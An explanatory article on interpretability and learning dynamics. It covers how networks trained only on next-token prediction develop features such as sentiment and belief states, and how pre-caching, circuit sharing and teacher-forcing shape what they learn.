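# Why training a neural network only to predict can give it capabilities nobody asked for

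## What does a prediction loss ask of a network?

A neural network trained only to predict the next piece of a sequence often develops features and skills that its training objective does not specify. A well-known early case is the "sentiment neuron", which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a network only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, with no labels marking the reviews as favourable or hostile. One of the network's 4,096 internal units nevertheless tracked this distinction.

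The network was recurrent, meaning that it read a text step by step and carried forward a fixed set of numbers as a running summary. Training took a month on four graphics processors. Radford and colleagues then took the 4,096 numbers left after the network had read a text and fitted a simple linear classifier to them, using labelled examples. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, the classifier reached 91.8% accuracy. The previous best, an ensemble of 30 models, had reached 90.2%. The classifier relied on surprisingly few of the numbers, called units, so the team looked for the ones that mattered. A threshold on a single unit classified the longer film reviews of the IMDB dataset with 92.30% accuracy, while all 4,096 units together reached only 92.88%. When the team held that unit at a positive or negative value, the network generated favourable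 or unfavourable reviews to match, though the negative ones sometimes included a cheerful sentence.

In the post announcing the result, OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the team wrote that they were "very surprised". They left open why the unit had formed, but guessed that sentiment is such a large part of a review that a feature for it helps to predict the text.

Later work cast doubt on the idea that one unit holds nearly all the sentiment information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the unit from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier on the other 4,095 units. Accuracy on the Treebank barely changed, going from 91.76% to 91.87%. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units each, and most of these beat the sentiment unit alone. The network's summary of a sentence was also fragile,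 since adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence cut the full classifier's accuracy to 52.17%. These findings concern where the information is located. They do not conflict with the earlier finding that overwriting the unit changes the generated text, because Donnelly and Roegiest changed only the classifier's inputs and left the network's own predictions alone.

### The loss and how training lowers it

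A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. In a language model, the calculation ends in a probability for every possible next token. A token is usually a word or a piece of a word, but in the 2017 network it was a single byte.

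Training needs a number for how bad those probabilities are. The usual choice, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, explain, is the cross-entropy loss. At each position it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next:

$$L_t = -\log_2 p(\text{correct next token})$$

The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If a network gives the right token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 2 bits; at 0.5 it is 1 bit, and at 1 it is zero. Training lowers the average loss over all positions. The 2017 network reached 1.12 bits per byte, about the same loss as giving the right byte a probability of 0.46 every time. Guessing uniformly among the 256 possible bytes would give a loss of 8 bits per byte.

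Gradient descent lowers the loss. For every weight in the network, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. It starts from the output and applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers. The training program then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats the process on the next batch of text. The 2017 network went through a million such steps.

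The loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct token. It has no terms for grammar, facts or sentiment, or for how the network should arrive at its answer. Two networks that give the same probabilities on the same text therefore have the same loss, however different they are inside. The loss constrains the inside of a network only through its outputs, and the architecture, the starting weights and the path of training determine the rest.

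### Inside a transformer

Most large language models today are transformers. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in the transformer chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, the network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original design). A stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more, then updates these vectors. Each layer reads a token's current vector and adds its result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

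Attention and feedforward components do the adding. Attention moves information between tokens. For the token at position $i$, it forms a weighted sum of vectors computed only from the tokens up to and including $i$, with more weight on those that match the current token's vector in some learned way. A feedforward component then processes each token's vector separately.

In this design, attention makes whatever the network computes at one token available at every later token. Each layer also uses the same weights at every position, so a training step that improves the calculation at the tenth token also changes it at the first and the thousandth, whether or not the change helps there.

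### Probes and interventions

Researchers mostly look for features in a transformer as directions in the residual stream, rather than as single units like the one the 2017 team found. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) defines a learned feature by a direction $w$. The feature's value is the dot product of $w$ with the residual stream vector $r$ at some layer and position. To find a direction that represents sentiment, for example, a researcher collects these vectors for many texts and trains a small model, called a probe, to predict each text's sentiment from them. The 2017 linear classifier was such a probe.

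A successful probe shows that a network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) make and illustrate this point in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* They extracted eight emotion directions, such as joy and anger, from two small Qwen2.5 models. Probes that read only the eight values along these directions classified tweets as positive or negative with 88.66% and 90.70% accuracy.

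To find out about use, researchers intervene: they change the internal activity and watch the output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives typical recipes. Steering adds a multiple of the direction $d$ to the activity $h$. Ablation removes the component along it:

$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)^\top d\big)\,d$$

Here $d$ has length 1 and $\mu$ is a reference point, so the formula removes variation along $d$ and leaves every perpendicular component unchanged. Any large enough disturbance may disrupt a network, so careful experimenters repeat the intervention along random directions, with changes of the same size.

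Khan and colleagues ran that comparison. Removing the space spanned by the emotion directions reduced the two models' accuracy on tweets by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing a random space with a matched effect on the activity. On film reviews the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, which were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. These effects are small given that the probes were around 90% accurate. Either the models make little use of the information the probes detect at that layer, or they also have it elsewhere, much as Donnelly and Roegiest found in the older network.

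Interventions can also give strongly positive results. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of transformers trained only on next-token prediction. They applied five methods to short template reviews and got similar directions. They then paired positive phrases with negative ones and, in one Pythia model, swapped only the component along the sentiment direction between the two. With the best of the five directions, the model's sentiment prediction flipped in 53.5% of pairs, against 0.6% for a random direction. Ablating the direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy on the Treebank. The 2017 finding therefore carries over to transformers, with better causal evidence than the original had.

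A single direction only partly describes how Llama, Mistral and Gemma models represent sentiment. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write matched positive and negative accounts of 221 events in different tones and for different audiences, 3,536 texts in all. They found a sentiment direction in these models that held steady across tones and audiences. After they removed it, the difference between the representations of a positive text and its negative counterpart kept 83% to 91% of its length, and part of what remained varied systematically with tone and audience. Length is a crude measure, since a short component can still strongly affect the output.

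### Three meanings of "unrelated"

Calling sentiment "unrelated" to predicting the next character can mean quite different things, which need different explanations.

Often "unrelated" means only that a feature does not appear in the loss formula, even though having it lowers the loss. Suppose a review begins "The film was", and that across all reviews the next word is "great" half the time and "awful" the other half. A network with no feature for sentiment can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. If the earlier sentences let it judge the tone correctly nine times in ten, it can give the likelier word a probability of 0.9, and the average loss falls to about 0.47 bits. In *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, Nolfi (2023) argues that language models acquire most of their surprising abilities indirectly like this, because predicting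 a text accurately requires understanding it. He compares this with evolution, where walking and flying arose as side effects of molecules replicating. He adds that the more indirect the link between a skill and the task, the less likely a network is to acquire the skill.

A feature can also help with a later prediction without helping with the current one. Tigges and colleagues found an example in GPT-2. Their template reviews ended "Conclusion: This movie is", which the model had to complete with a word such as "great" or "terrible". The token after the last "movie" is "is" regardless of the review's sentiment, but certain attention heads still wrote that sentiment into the residual stream at "movie", and other heads read it from there to choose the final word. The loss can encourage this because it adds up the errors at all positions. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*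 (2024) writes out the gradient and isolates the terms that link a calculation at one position to the loss at a later one. These terms encourage pre-caching, which means computing something at one token because later predictions will use it.

The third possibility is that the feature doesn't help reduce the loss at any position. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) study this in classifiers in *Feature Contamination*. In their mathematical model, each input mixes "core" features, which determine the correct label, with "background" features that are statistically independent of it. A network could ignore the background and still classify perfectly. They prove that a simple two-layer network trained by gradient descent learns background features anyway. Because these features don't improve classification, the reason the network learns them has to come from how training works.

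Which of these cases a feature falls into depends on which token positions one considers. Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless for next-token prediction if some optimal predictor of the next token does not compute it. This definition considers only one position, so it covers features that help with later predictions as well as features that never help. They also describe an intermediate case, circuit sharing, in which a network computes a feature at a token where it will never be used because the same weights compute it at other tokens where it helps.

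### Features, skills and aims

The sentiment unit is a feature, a number inside the network that varies with a property of the text. A skill is something the system can do, such as sorting reviews or picking up a new task from examples in a prompt. A network can encode a property without having a skill that makes full use of it. Radford and colleagues needed labelled examples and a separate classifier to sort reviews using the unit, and the Qwen models encode far more sentiment along the emotion directions than their answers seem to depend on.

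To say that a system also has an aim is to claim that it chooses its outputs to bring about some result, and would choose others if those stopped working. In the sentiment experiments, overwriting the unit changed the tone of the reviews, which shows that the unit affects the text. The experiments offer no evidence that the network chose its text to bring about a result.

Prediction is also only part of how the models people use today are trained. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages: next-token prediction on enormous amounts of text, further prediction on examples of instructions with good responses, and training on people's preferences between responses, by reinforcement learning or similar methods. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and the score can reward things that predicting text doesn't require. A skill in a finished assistant may therefore come from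 any of these stages, or from several.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, report a case where the effects of prediction training and later training are hard to separate. They found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering with the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity by 212 points on a chess-style rating of the model's preferences, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. They propose that a feature for frustration helps the model predict text because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and that later training draws on the same concepts to shape the assistant's behaviour. This is plausible, but steering the finished model alone cannot show how much each stage contributed. Models trained only to predict,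 such as GPT-2, Pythia and the 2017 model trained on reviews, give clearer evidence of what prediction contributes, though they are much weaker than models now in use.

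## Why can better prediction require skills nobody named?

A network can predict the words of a review better if it keeps track of the review's tone. Tracking anything else about a source that affects its output, such as the rules of a game or a writer's native language, also helps. These hidden facts make up the source's latent state. According to the latent-state argument, a predictor can reach the lowest possible loss only if it infers whatever the text so far reveals about the latent state and uses that to predict what comes next.

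Ilya Sutskever, who worked on the sentiment neuron, argued in a 2023 podcast interview that to predict the next token well, you have to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) quote him in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* and remark that the intuition is natural but not formal. A very small example makes the argument more exact.

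Suppose every document in a training set reads either "a x a" or "b x b", with equal chance. The first letter is unpredictable, so even the best predictor has an average loss of 1 bit on it. The x adds no loss, because it always comes second. The third letter adds another bit unless the predictor keeps a record of the first, so keeping that record cuts the total loss from 2 bits per document to 1.

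After the first letter, the next token is x in both kinds of document. A predictor scored only on that token would not need to distinguish "a" from "b", but the loss also covers the third letter. A recurrent network must keep the distinction in its running summary, because it cannot recover it later. A transformer may not have to, because attention lets it look back at the first letter. So Shai and colleagues treat the argument as a theorem for recurrent networks and as a hypothesis for transformers.

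### Belief states

Most sources reveal their latent state only partly, so the best a predictor can do is assign a probability to each state the source might be in. This distribution is called a belief state, though the term doesn't imply conviction or awareness.

Shai and colleagues work with hidden Markov models, which are simple artificial sources. Such a source is always in one of a few hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to a next state, with fixed probabilities. If $\eta$ is the list of probabilities that a predictor gives to the states, then after token $x$ the correct new list is

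$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Row $i$, column $j$ of the table $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability that a source in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The update applies Bayes' rule once per token, and the denominator, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats forever. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point and sees "01" can work out that the random bit comes next. Someone who sees "10" can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the start of a cycle. For both readers, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the first reader knows that the token after that will be 0, while for the second reader the chance of a 0 is one in four. A predictor that treated the two cases alike would predict the next token just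 as well, but would do worse on the one after it.

Shai and colleagues tested whether trained networks keep such cases apart by training small transformers on two sources. The first, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points that a reader can reach form a fractal. The team fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three probabilities, and the mapped activity reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the fitted map placed every point at the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone had not produced the fractal.

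The fractal is the best-known picture from this work, but it is weak evidence that the network keeps information beyond what it needs to predict the next token. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that in Mess3, each belief state can be calculated linearly from the next-token probabilities. A network that represented only those probabilities would therefore produce the same picture.

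The second source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It gives the better test because many of its 36 belief states share the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these states. These distances closely matched those between the true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched those between the next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). So the network distinguished belief states even when they had the same next-token prediction. The team found this geometry only when they combined all the layers. That makes sense for the last layer, which needs to represent only the next-token prediction.

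The sources were tiny, with three to five hidden states each, and the team did not intervene on the networks to check that they used what the probes found. A network can also predict well without representing the belief states linearly. Someone else had already set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the second task perfectly without a linear representation. The linear form must therefore come from training rather than from the task.

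Later work has moved towards more realistic cases. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how attention limits the updates a transformer can make, which distorts the ideal geometry. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to sources made of interacting agents. Balcells and colleagues studied six open language models with no special training. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they designed for the study. The language models had to learn the pattern from the prompt alone, which is called in-context learning. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99.

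Those values overstate the case somewhat, because probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before. The interventions are more convincing. When Balcells and colleagues overwrote the belief state at the last ten positions, the predictions moved towards those that the new belief state implied, while a random belief state had no such effect. The part of the belief state that matters most here is the part that doesn't affect the next token, and they could not settle whether it influences later predictions. The models also fell well short of the ideal. Within each family of sources, Qwen3.5-9B was typically only about as accurate as a predictor that looks at the last three to five letters.

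### Why a lower loss should bring combinations of skills

Nobody can write down the latent state of ordinary language, let alone calculate the right beliefs about it. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, avoid this problem by leaving the skills unnamed. Their graph has skills on one side and short texts on the other, with a line from each text to every skill a reader needs to understand it. Their example is Terry Winograd's sentence about city councilmen who refused demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Working out who "they" are takes grammar, an understanding of causes, and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations. A person has no doubt about the answer, so a model that gives each group a probability of 0.5 incurs an avoidable loss of 1 bit when it has to predict which group is meant.

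The theory concerns this avoidable part of the loss, which Arora and Goyal call the excess. The rest is the entropy of language, which no predictor can escape because writers really do have choices. They start from an empirical scaling law for a family of models called Chinchilla:

$$L = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 1.61 represents the entropy of language, and the other two terms are the excess loss above it. Increasing both $N$ and $D$ tenfold roughly halves the excess, even though the total loss may barely change.

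Besides the scaling law, the theory assumes that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a text, and that the error on these questions closely tracks the excess loss. It also assumes that each text uses $k$ skills drawn at random from the whole set.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on a tenth of all texts. It could lack a few skills altogether, but not many, because each failed text also uses other skills drawn at random, which spreads the failures across skills. If each text uses eight skills, the theorem's inequality guarantees that at least 80% of the skills have an error rate of about 31% or less.

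Arora and Goyal extend this to pairs of skills by joining texts two at a time. Each double text uses $2k$ random skills, which can be treated as $k$ random pairs, and it contains a mistake up to twice as often as a single text. If a larger model has half the excess loss, the two factors cancel, and the guarantee for single skills now holds for pairs. Another tenfold increase in scale extends it to groups of four. With 10,000 skills there are about 400 trillion such groups, far too many for a training set to contain. A model that can handle even a tenth of them must be combining skills in ways that did not appear in its training.

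This argument depends heavily on its assumptions. Fresh text is full of new combinations of skills, so a model with a low loss on fresh text must predict such combinations well. The theory takes that low loss from the scaling law and doesn't explain how a network achieves it. Real skills probably don't mix at random either, since a text about contract law rarely requires knowledge of knitting. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as science or news, but they can't predict how fast the loss falls within each one. Still, the argument about spreading is sound. Where skills mix widely, the excess loss can't fall far unless most of the skills improve, including those nobody has listed.

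### How much comes from word counts alone

Simple word statistics can explain some of the structure inside language models. For example, models represent the months of the year as points around a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this circle from how often pairs of words appear near each other, so the circle alone doesn't show that a model understands the calendar.

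They begin with word embeddings, a simple method that gives each word a vector based only on such counts. The method in effect builds a table whose entry for words $i$ and $j$ is roughly

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

Each entry in the table measures how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance. The embeddings keep the strongest patterns in the table. If the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the strongest patterns across the months are a sine wave and a cosine wave, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Similar reasoning predicts an open curve for historical years and a rough map for US states. The predicted shapes also match the representations inside large language models, although the proofs cover only word embeddings.

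Karkada and colleagues then took a table of how often words appear near each other in Wikipedia and deleted every count for a pair of months. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words supplied the missing information. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". The time of year is a latent variable that affects many words at once, so this account is largely compatible with the latent-state argument. It shows how easily a network can learn some latent facts without inferring anything about the particular text it is processing.

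Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, make a similar case for next-token training itself. Their table records which words follow which contexts. In a toy dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is" followed by a name, the strongest pattern in the table separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. Their analysis implies that training picks up the strongest patterns first. To simplify the mathematics, they optimize the vector for each context directly instead of having the network compute it from the words, so their result can't explain how a network handles contexts that weren't in its training data.

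In other cases, pair counts explain nothing. In the source that emits two random bits and then compares them, no two tokens are correlated, so a table of pairs would contain nothing useful. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this source, and it still learned the belief states.

### The best predictor and the trained one

A very good predictor must have these skills, but gradient descent may not produce such a predictor. A common defence of next-token prediction is that the probability of any sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. A good enough next-token predictor could therefore reproduce any source, including one that plans. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept this but deny that training will always find such a predictor, and they devised a path-finding task on which training fails to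 find one.

Each problem describes a star-shaped graph, with several arms of equal length leaving a central node. The nodes are labeled with random numbers. The prompt lists the links in random order, then gives the central node as the start and the end of one arm as the goal. The network has to write out the path between them. If the arms are 5→7→2→9 and 5→3→8→4, and the goal is 9, the answer is 5, 7, 2, 9. The only difficulty is choosing 7 over 3, and the easy way to do this is to work backwards from 9 to 2, then to 7, then to 5.

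During training, however, the network receives the correct answer up to the token it has to predict, a practice called teacher-forcing. When it has to predict the 2, it already has the 7, so it only needs to find the link that starts at 7. It can then find the 9 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once the network has learned this lookup, predicting the later nodes no longer pushes it to learn the backward search.

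That leaves the network only the first choice to learn from. If it gets one step of the backward search wrong, it will usually end up with the wrong arm, just as if it had got every step wrong. With $C$ candidate operations for each of $l$ steps, training would have to search through about $C^l$ combinations with no partial credit to guide it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed this by training two transformers and a recurrent-style network called Mamba on 200,000 examples, until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of exactly the same shape with $d$ arms, the networks found the right path about one time in $d$, no better than guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The same kinds of network could learn the task, and did when the training answers ran backwards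 from the goal. Searching backwards would also have lowered the loss. With two arms, a network that guesses the first node and looks up the rest has a loss of 1 bit per new problem, while one that searches backwards has a loss of zero.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) disputes what the failure means. Training on a constant supply of new graphs did not fix it, even when the graphs had only nine nodes, so memorising the training set can't be the whole explanation. But small changes to the task did make it learnable, most of them with ordinary next-token training. Two such changes were using any node on the correct arm as the training target, instead of always the last, and mixing graphs with arms of different lengths. Both leave the cheat available, so the cheat alone can't explain the failure. Frydenlund's explanation is that the changes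 add shorter versions of the same backward search, which the original task lacks.

This is a good answer to the claim that next-token training can't learn such a search at all. It is less reassuring about larger problems, because all of Frydenlund's methods stopped working as the graphs grew. Frydenlund also doubts that the task has much to do with planning, since some models failed to trace an arm even after correctly naming the node at one end of it.

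Changing the loss helps more. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-arm experiment and found that next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data it used. Training the network to predict the next two tokens at each step raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples. On trees that branch at every step, where looking up the next link no longer gives the answer, next-token training improved with more data and larger networks but still did worse than multi-token training in most settings. On a set of logic puzzles that require a full solution before the first token, next-token training reached 10.4%, against 87.5% for training on seven tokens at a time. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on mazes and Sudoku from another method, which makes the network work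 out several future tokens before it outputs the next one.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the same failure would affect story-writing, where an author may need to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict, even though the conflict comes first on the page. They did not test this. Frydenlund argues that richer tasks are less vulnerable because they contain many easier versions of their hard parts. Ordinary text plausibly contains such easier versions too, but neither side has measured how often.

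In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) used one huge star for every path-finding problem and left it out of the prompt. The network had to memorise the links in its weights from examples of single links and some complete paths. It then found paths it had never seen in full, even on massive graphs. Its vectors for the nodes reflected distances across the whole graph, including between nodes that never appeared together in training. A plain table of links would have fitted the single-link examples equally well, yet this global map emerged even when the researchers trained networks on those examples alone. In a simpler model, they traced such maps to gradient descent's tendency to favour the broadest patterns in the data, but it is still unclear why full transformers learn the map rather than the table.

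## How does a next-token loss build features the next token does not need?

In documents that read either "a x a" or "b x b", the first letter doesn't help a network predict the x. Rofin and colleagues would call a record of that letter useless at that point, meaning only that it doesn't help predict the immediate next token. Keeping the record still lowers the total loss, because the third letter matches the first.

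Gradient descent can build such a feature only if an error at one token changes the weights that compute something at another. Rofin and colleagues work out the ways this happens. They split the gradient into three parts and estimate how much each contributed to a given feature over all of training.

### Splitting the gradient

Backpropagation adds up each weight's effects on the loss along every route through the network. Some routes pass through the residual stream vector at layer $k$ and position $i$, and others bypass it. A stop-gradient operation on this vector separates the two. It leaves the vector unchanged while the network makes its predictions, but backpropagation treats the vector as a constant, so the gradient omits any effect a weight has through it.

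Let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, and $\tilde L_j$ the same loss with the stop-gradient in place. The two are equal as numbers, but their gradients differ by exactly the part that passes through the vector. The three parts are

$$\text{direct} = \nabla L_i - \nabla \tilde L_i$$

$$\text{pre-cached} = \sum_{j>i} \left(\nabla L_j - \nabla \tilde L_j\right)$$

$$\text{shared} = \sum_{\text{all } j} \nabla \tilde L_j$$

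The direct part comes from the prediction made at the vector's own position. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions, which use the vector through attention. The shared part covers every route that bypasses the vector, but it can still affect the vector because a transformer uses the same weights at every position.

The direct, pre-cached and shared parts add up exactly to the full gradient of the loss, whatever the network has learned, because each term subtracted in the first two parts is added back once in the shared part.

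A network with a single weight $v$ is enough to show the parts. Suppose it reads 2 and then 3. At the first position, it computes $h = 2v$ and uses that as its prediction. At the second position, attention adds $h$ to $3v$, so the prediction is $5v$. The correct answers are 2 and 4, and the loss at each position is half the squared error.

If $v = 1$, the first prediction is right and the second is too high by 1. The direct part for $h$ is 0 because the first position has no error. The second position contributes a gradient of 5, of which 2 passes through $h$ (the pre-cached part) and 3 bypasses it (the shared part). Gradient descent will therefore lower $v$ and change $h$, even though $h$ already gave the right prediction at its own position.

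The labels depend on which vector one chooses. The 3 that counts as shared for $h$ would count as direct for the vector at the second position.

### Adding up the influence on one feature

The gradient changes all the weights at once, so its size says little about any particular feature. Rofin and colleagues measure how far a feature still is from its final form. If a probe finds the feature along direction $w$, the mismatch is

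$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w\cdot r_{\theta} - w\cdot r_{\theta^*}\right)^2$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the residual stream vector under the current weights and $r_{\theta^*}$ is the vector for the same input in the finished network. The influence of one part of the gradient is the rate at which a small training step along that part reduces the mismatch. It is positive when the part moves the feature towards its final form and negative when it moves the feature away.

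Adding the influences over all training steps $t$ approximately recovers the mismatch at the start:

$$R_{\text{start}} \approx \eta \sum_{t}\left(I_t^{\text{direct}} + I_t^{\text{pre-cached}} + I_t^{\text{shared}}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of a training step. The formula is only approximate because it treats each step as a straight line on a curved surface, which works well when the steps are small.

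The method requires two training runs because the direction $w$ comes from a probe on the finished network. The team trains the network, fits the probes, and then trains again from the same starting weights with the same data in the same order, computing the three parts for every batch of this second run. They also adapt the calculation to Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent that averages recent gradients and rescales the step for each weight. They keep a separate average for each part but use the same rescaling for all three, so that the parts still add up to the actual step.

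Retraining a large language model for this purpose would cost too much, so the full method is practical only for small networks. The method also measures progress towards the direction the finished network uses, so if a network first encoded a property along another direction and later moved it, the sum would not include the early learning.

### Pre-caching or breadcrumbs?

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, by Wu, Morris and Levine, offers two explanations for why a language model's activity at one token often contains information about tokens several places ahead. One is pre-caching, a term the paper introduced. The other, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, is that the features that best predict the present token happen to help with later ones too. In a recipe, for instance, a feature for baking helps to predict the next word and probably also the word five places on.

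They proposed to tell these apart by "myopic" training, which blocks the gradient from each loss to the activity at earlier positions. The network still predicts in the usual way, with later tokens reading from earlier ones, but training no longer adjusts the weights to make earlier activity more helpful to later predictions. They call the resulting rise in loss the myopia gap, and use it to measure how much the network benefits from pre-caching.

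They first tried this on an artificial task where pre-caching should help a great deal. At each step the network receives a random number and a switch, which is on with probability $p$. The correct output is the number itself when the switch is off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers $x$ when it is on. The sine of the current number is never part of the current answer, but a two-layer network does best to compute each sine as its number arrives, because computing ten at once in the last layer is much harder.

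The normally trained networks learned to pre-cache, which shows that transformers do so when a task requires it. Probes found the sine of the current number after the first layer, and the sines of earlier numbers only after the second. This held even at $p = 0.01$, where about 90% of the sines never enter any answer. The normally trained networks had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, while the myopic ones had losses between 0.97 and 1.26. Always outputting zero would give a loss of 1.26 on the same scale.

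### Two counting tasks

Myopic training removes pre-caching but not circuit sharing. To remove sharing as well, Rofin and colleagues use "untied training", which gives the network one set of weights for positions before a chosen point and another for positions after it. Later positions can still use the activity produced at earlier ones. If training is both untied and myopic, nothing that happens after the chosen point can affect the weights used before it.

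They tested all four combinations on two tasks with a vocabulary of three letters. Each sequence has ten random letters followed by ten letters that depend on them. In the Majority task, the second half repeats the most frequent letter of the first half. In Conditioned Majority, it repeats the letter that most often came right after an A. If several letters tie, the second half draws from all of them.

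A shorter version, with seven random letters, can be worked by hand:

A C B A C B B

B appears three times and the other letters twice each, so in Majority the sequence continues with B. Both times an A appears, C follows it, so in Conditioned Majority the sequence continues with C.

The simplest way for a two-layer transformer to solve Conditioned Majority is to mark each letter that follows an A, which here means the Cs in second and fifth place. When the first half ends, attention in the second layer can find and count the marked letters. This is similar to an induction head, a circuit that finds what followed an earlier occurrence of a token.

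At second place, though, the mark doesn't help the network predict the next letter. That letter is random, so the network can do no better than give each of the three letters a probability of one third, with or without the mark. The mark becomes useful only at seventh place, where the network must predict C. The loss there sends a gradient back through attention to the vectors at second and fifth place, and for those vectors this gradient is pre-cached.

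In Majority, the feature is the most frequent letter so far, which is again useless until the random letters end. But here the network can compute the count in one step when it becomes useful, by attending equally to all earlier letters. Since the same weights run at every position, they also produce a running count at positions where it makes no difference, an effect called circuit sharing.

Rofin and colleagues trained each version with ten random seeds. The table gives the average accuracy on the first letter of the second half.

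| Task | Normal | Untied | Myopic | Myopic and untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Conditioned Majority | 99% | 100% | 76% | 76% |

Without pre-caching, the networks could still do Majority but never properly learned Conditioned Majority. Similarly, probes on the random half recovered both features least reliably from networks with neither pre-caching nor weight sharing, and restoring either one made recovery more reliable.

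The influence scores only partly support this account. In Majority, the feature was mostly shared until the tenth letter, where the network first needs it, and then the balance reversed. In Conditioned Majority, the pre-cached part built the mark in the untied networks, as expected. In the normal networks, no part clearly dominated, and the probes did worse than in the untied ones. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the normal networks found a less robust shortcut. A network can thus solve the task almost perfectly without clearly showing the circuit the task was designed to require.

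They also applied the scores to a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, where pre-caching and sharing supported features for squares that don't affect the next legal moves.

### How much language depends on pre-caching

Ordinary text doesn't come with a known solution, so the evidence there comes mostly from how much myopic training raises the loss. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2's smallest architecture, with 124 million weights, on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The normal network reached a loss of 3.28 nats and the myopic one 3.40 nats. A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.

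For comparison, they trained a version that could not read earlier tokens, and its loss was 5.33. The myopic network therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. It did better than the normal network at the very start of a passage, where there is little earlier activity to read, but soon fell behind. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models do.

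They also trained Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights and found that the gap grew with size from 70 million weights upwards. However, these models had already gone through ordinary training, so they presumably relied on some pre-caching from the beginning. Part of the gap may therefore come from disrupting existing circuits, and larger models may have had more of them. The trend fits the idea that pre-caching matters more at scale, but myopic training from scratch would test this better.

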